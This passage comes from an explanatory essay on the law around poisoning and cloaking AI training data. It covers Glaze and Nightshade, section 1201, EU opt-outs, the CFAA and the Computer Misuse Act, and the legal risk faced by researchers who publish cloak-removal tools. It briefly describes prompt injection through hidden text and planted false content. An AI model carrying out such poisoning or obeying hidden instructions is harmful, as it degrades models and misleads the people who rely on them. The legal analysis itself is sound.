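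If a court ever ruled that a cloak is an access control, developers who remove cloaks could owe large damages. Damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, and Novaknown cites SerpApi's calculation that Google's own count of queries would come to $7.06 trillion at the minimum rate. If one picture in a thousand in a set of 600 million carried a cloak, and each removal counted as a separate act, cleaning those pictures would expose the developer to between $120 million and $1.5 billion in damages. Dropping them from the set would cost almost nothing.

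Owners have few alternatives under state law. The judges in the Ziff Davis and Reddit cases dismissed claims for unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at someone else's expense) because federal copyright law displaces overlapping state claims.

### The opt-out in European law

European law is more likely to protect a cloak. Article 6 of the 2001 copyright directive requires member states to protect "effective" technological measures against people who knowingly bypass them. Its definition includes encryption, scrambling or "other transformation of the work", and a perturbation is plainly a transformation. The measure must also achieve its protective aim. A Helsinki court held in 2007 that DVD encryption no longer did, since programs to defeat it were widely available, but an appeals court reversed that ruling the next year. A defendant could make the same argument against Glaze by pointing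 to noisy upscaling.

Article 6 also has to work alongside the text-and-data-mining exception in the 2019 copyright directive. Article 4 of that directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners can't opt out of.

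A European developer that ignores a valid reservation therefore loses the exception and may be infringing copyright, while an American developer that ignores robots.txt is not liable under section 1201 for doing so. The format of the reservation also matters. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the German group that compiled the image dataset used to train many image generators, for copying one of his photographs. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeals court ruled for LAION, partly because the photo agency had written its objection in ordinary prose, which was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021.

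A cloak is a poor way to reserve rights because it doesn't state any terms, so a European artist who wants legal as well as technical protection should also opt out openly. The opt-out might also support a claim under Article 6 by showing that the cloak guards against a use the artist has forbidden.

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt, consider other widely used machine-readable signals, and not circumvent effective technological measures as Article 6 defines them. The code specifically mentions paywalls and subscriptions but not perturbations, so a signatory could purify Glazed pictures and argue that it had kept its promise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google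 signed the code, and Meta refused.

### Whether a poisoner could be liable

A developer taking legal action against poisoners in the United States would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. HubSpot's *Poisoning your enemies is generally frowned upon* discusses a scholarly paper that suggests data poisoning could violate the act, and notes that there was no direct precedent. Britain's equivalent is section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

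| Element | CFAA damage clause | Computer Misuse Act, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Knowingly causing the transmission of a program, information, code or command | Any unauthorised act in relation to a computer |
| State of mind | Intent to cause damage | Intent to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or recklessness about it |
| Harm | Actual damage to data, a program or a system | None, if the state of mind is proved |
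| Permission | The damage is "without authorization" | The person responsible for the computer hasn't consented |
| Maximum sentence | Ten years for a first offence with serious losses | Ten years |

The British offence is broader as written, because it covers recklessness and mentions the reliability of data. Both laws are hard to apply to poisoning because the poisoner usually doesn't send anything. The company's crawler requests the page, and the company chooses to train on it.

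British judges have limited that kind of consent. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to receive ordinary messages but not a flood meant to disrupt the system. A prosecutor could argue that a crawler's operator likewise consents to collect ordinary pages but not pages written to spoil its model. The defence would point out that Lennon sent his emails to a company that hadn't asked for them, whereas a crawler fetches pages itself.

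In the United States, the argument would depend on the meaning of "damage" in the CFAA, which covers any impairment of the integrity of data or a program. That could describe a model that has learned falsehoods, but the training software worked as designed and no stored file changed. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described the statute as concerned with technological harms, such as corrupted files. A court could read that description as either including or excluding poisoned models.

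An artist who cloaks their own paintings faces little legal risk. Cloaking is meant to protect the work, artists may alter their own paintings, and a mimic who downloads one has no contract with the artist. Nightshade carries slightly more risk because it is designed to change what a model learns. Its makers' statement that they don't want to break models would help a user with the same intention. In Britain, an artist who knew that the picture might impair a model could be reckless, but a prosecutor would still have to show that posting their own picture on their own page was an unauthorised act on somebody else's computer.

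A site owner who serves false pages to crawlers has a reasonable defence if the crawlers ignored a clear refusal. AI companies have often argued that public web pages are open to everyone, and they would find it hard to argue as well that owners must publish only true content on them. The defence is weaker for Poison Fountain, because its stated aim of damaging AI is close to an admission of intent and its feed lacks instructions that would keep compliant crawlers away. Operators of participating sites could be in a better position if they added those instructions themselves, as elmuerte's forum add-on does by default.

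Hidden instructions are legally riskier than false facts. Eric Bailey's hidden text was meant to make a model waste computing time, which is closer to a "command" that impairs a system. Lawyers call this prompt injection, and *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, examines when it could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Someone who plants falsehoods on another company's platform has the weakest position of the three. They can't claim to be altering their own work, and most platforms' terms forbid deceptive posts. The platform could close their accounts or sue for breach of contract, though its losses would be hard to prove. Reddit tolerates r/poisonai as satire. A false story about a named person may also be defamatory if readers could take it seriously, which is more likely when an AI summary leaves out the joke. American law often protects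 obvious parody of public figures, so the rabies story would be a poor test case. The case against the alleged football impostor rests on taking money from women by deception, which is a crime whether or not an AI summary is involved.

Contract law could matter more to people who sell their work. A photographer who licensed a collection for training but delivered poisoned files would almost certainly breach the agreement. With FunPoison, the owner can avoid that problem by giving paying customers a clean copy.

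A bystander who followed poisoned medical advice would have to sue for negligence or a similar wrong. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who ate deadly mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia lost their case against its publisher, because the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. A person who deliberately wrote a false entry would face a much greater risk of liability. American courts also limit the traps people may set on their own property. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), Iowa's highest court upheld damages for a burglar shot by a spring gun in an empty farmhouse. Ruining a training run is far less serious than shooting someone, but putting a false drug dose on a page meant only for crawlers is closer, because the author may foresee that a patient will eventually read it.

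A developer that sued would mainly struggle with proof. It would have to identify the poisoner, show that particular pages got through its filters, and measure how much worse they made the model. The defendant could request records of what the company had crawled and whether it had respected the owner's refusal. A company that won't publicly describe its training data has good reason to avoid disclosing those records, and filtering the pages is cheaper than suing.

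### Researchers who publish removal tools

Researchers who study cloaks could face more legal risk under section 1201 than companies that remove them in private. If a cloak counts as either kind of protection, the ban on supplying tools applies to software whose main purpose is to defeat the cloak. LightShed would be an obvious candidate. An ordinary image editor such as FLUX would not, because removing perturbations is a tiny part of what people use it for.

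Section 1201 has an exemption for encryption research, but it covers scrambling and descrambling information with mathematical formulas, and it isn't clear that a perturbation qualifies. The exemption also requires a lawfully obtained copy and a good-faith attempt to get permission. Courts consider whether the researcher spread the findings in a way that advances knowledge and told the copyright owner about them. A researcher may share a tool for removing protection with collaborators, but the statute doesn't plainly allow anyone to post it publicly.

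The exemption for security testing fits even less well, since it covers testing a computer for flaws with its owner's consent. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions for people who bypass access controls. The U.S. Copyright Office explains that this process can't exempt people who supply the tools, so only Congress could exempt them. In 2024 the Librarian turned down a proposed exemption for researchers who test AI systems for bias, because section 1201 didn't appear to be what was stopping them.

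Several common practices lower the risk. Many experiments use paintings by Van Gogh and other long-dead artists, whose work is out of copyright, and Google's defeat confirms that section 1201 protects only copyrighted works. Hönig and colleagues warned the Glaze team before they published, and LightShed's developers share their code only on request. Publishing a paper that describes a method is also safer than releasing a finished program, though Felten's team received a legal threat over a paper.

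An individual artist could sue even if the Glaze team never does. In the Reddit case, the court held that people injured by the circumvention can sue even if they don't own the copyright. A platform that cloaked its members' pictures might therefore also try to sue, if its members had authorised the protection.

Researchers who deliberately poison models worry instead about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Albert and colleagues note that 23 AI experts had called for legal and technical protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, because it was unclear how laws such as the CFAA apply to them. Researchers avoid this issue if they train a model on their own computers, as in the 250-document study, but not if they add poison to the live web to see whether a commercial model picks it up.

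### Which rulings would prolong poisoning

A court decision that a perturbation is an access control would do more than anything else to keep artists cloaking their work. The cloak would protect a picture even if it didn't fool a model, because a developer that detected it would risk damages by removing it. Companies would probably drop the cloaked pictures, which would suit people who want to stay out of training but not people who want to damage models.

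Legally classifying a cloak as a copy control would do little to help anyone. Developers could remove cloaks from pictures anyway, but public research on removal would become riskier, so artists would learn less about whether their protection still worked.

Broad fair use rulings would also prolong poisoning. If American courts let developers train on anything they can reach and keep treating robots.txt as a mere request, owners who want to refuse will have to rely on technical barriers or on poisoning their data. Strong legal protection for barriers against bots would push owners towards blocking, because website owners could sue the operator of a crawler that got past them and would gain little by also feeding it nonsense. But artists who post on Instagram or ArtStation would depend on the platform to build the barrier and to use it on their behalf.

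A law requiring AI companies to get permission before training on people's work, or a European opt-out that regulators enforce, would remove the main grievance of people like the Nightshade team, though not of those who object to AI itself. Enforcement would have to let artists find out what a company trained on, or they would still suspect it of using their work against their wishes.

A successful prosecution of a poisoner would stop some kinds of poisoning more easily than others. The University of Chicago, the makers of ShieldFont and Cloudflare are all easy to find, and a conviction for something like Nightshade could make a university withdraw it within days, though copies already on artists' computers would keep working, as DeCSS did. Poison Fountain's anonymous operators would be harder to find, but the feed depends on one developer, so identifying that person could end it. Planted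 stories would be the hardest to stop, because anyone with a Reddit account can write one and most such stories break no criminal law.
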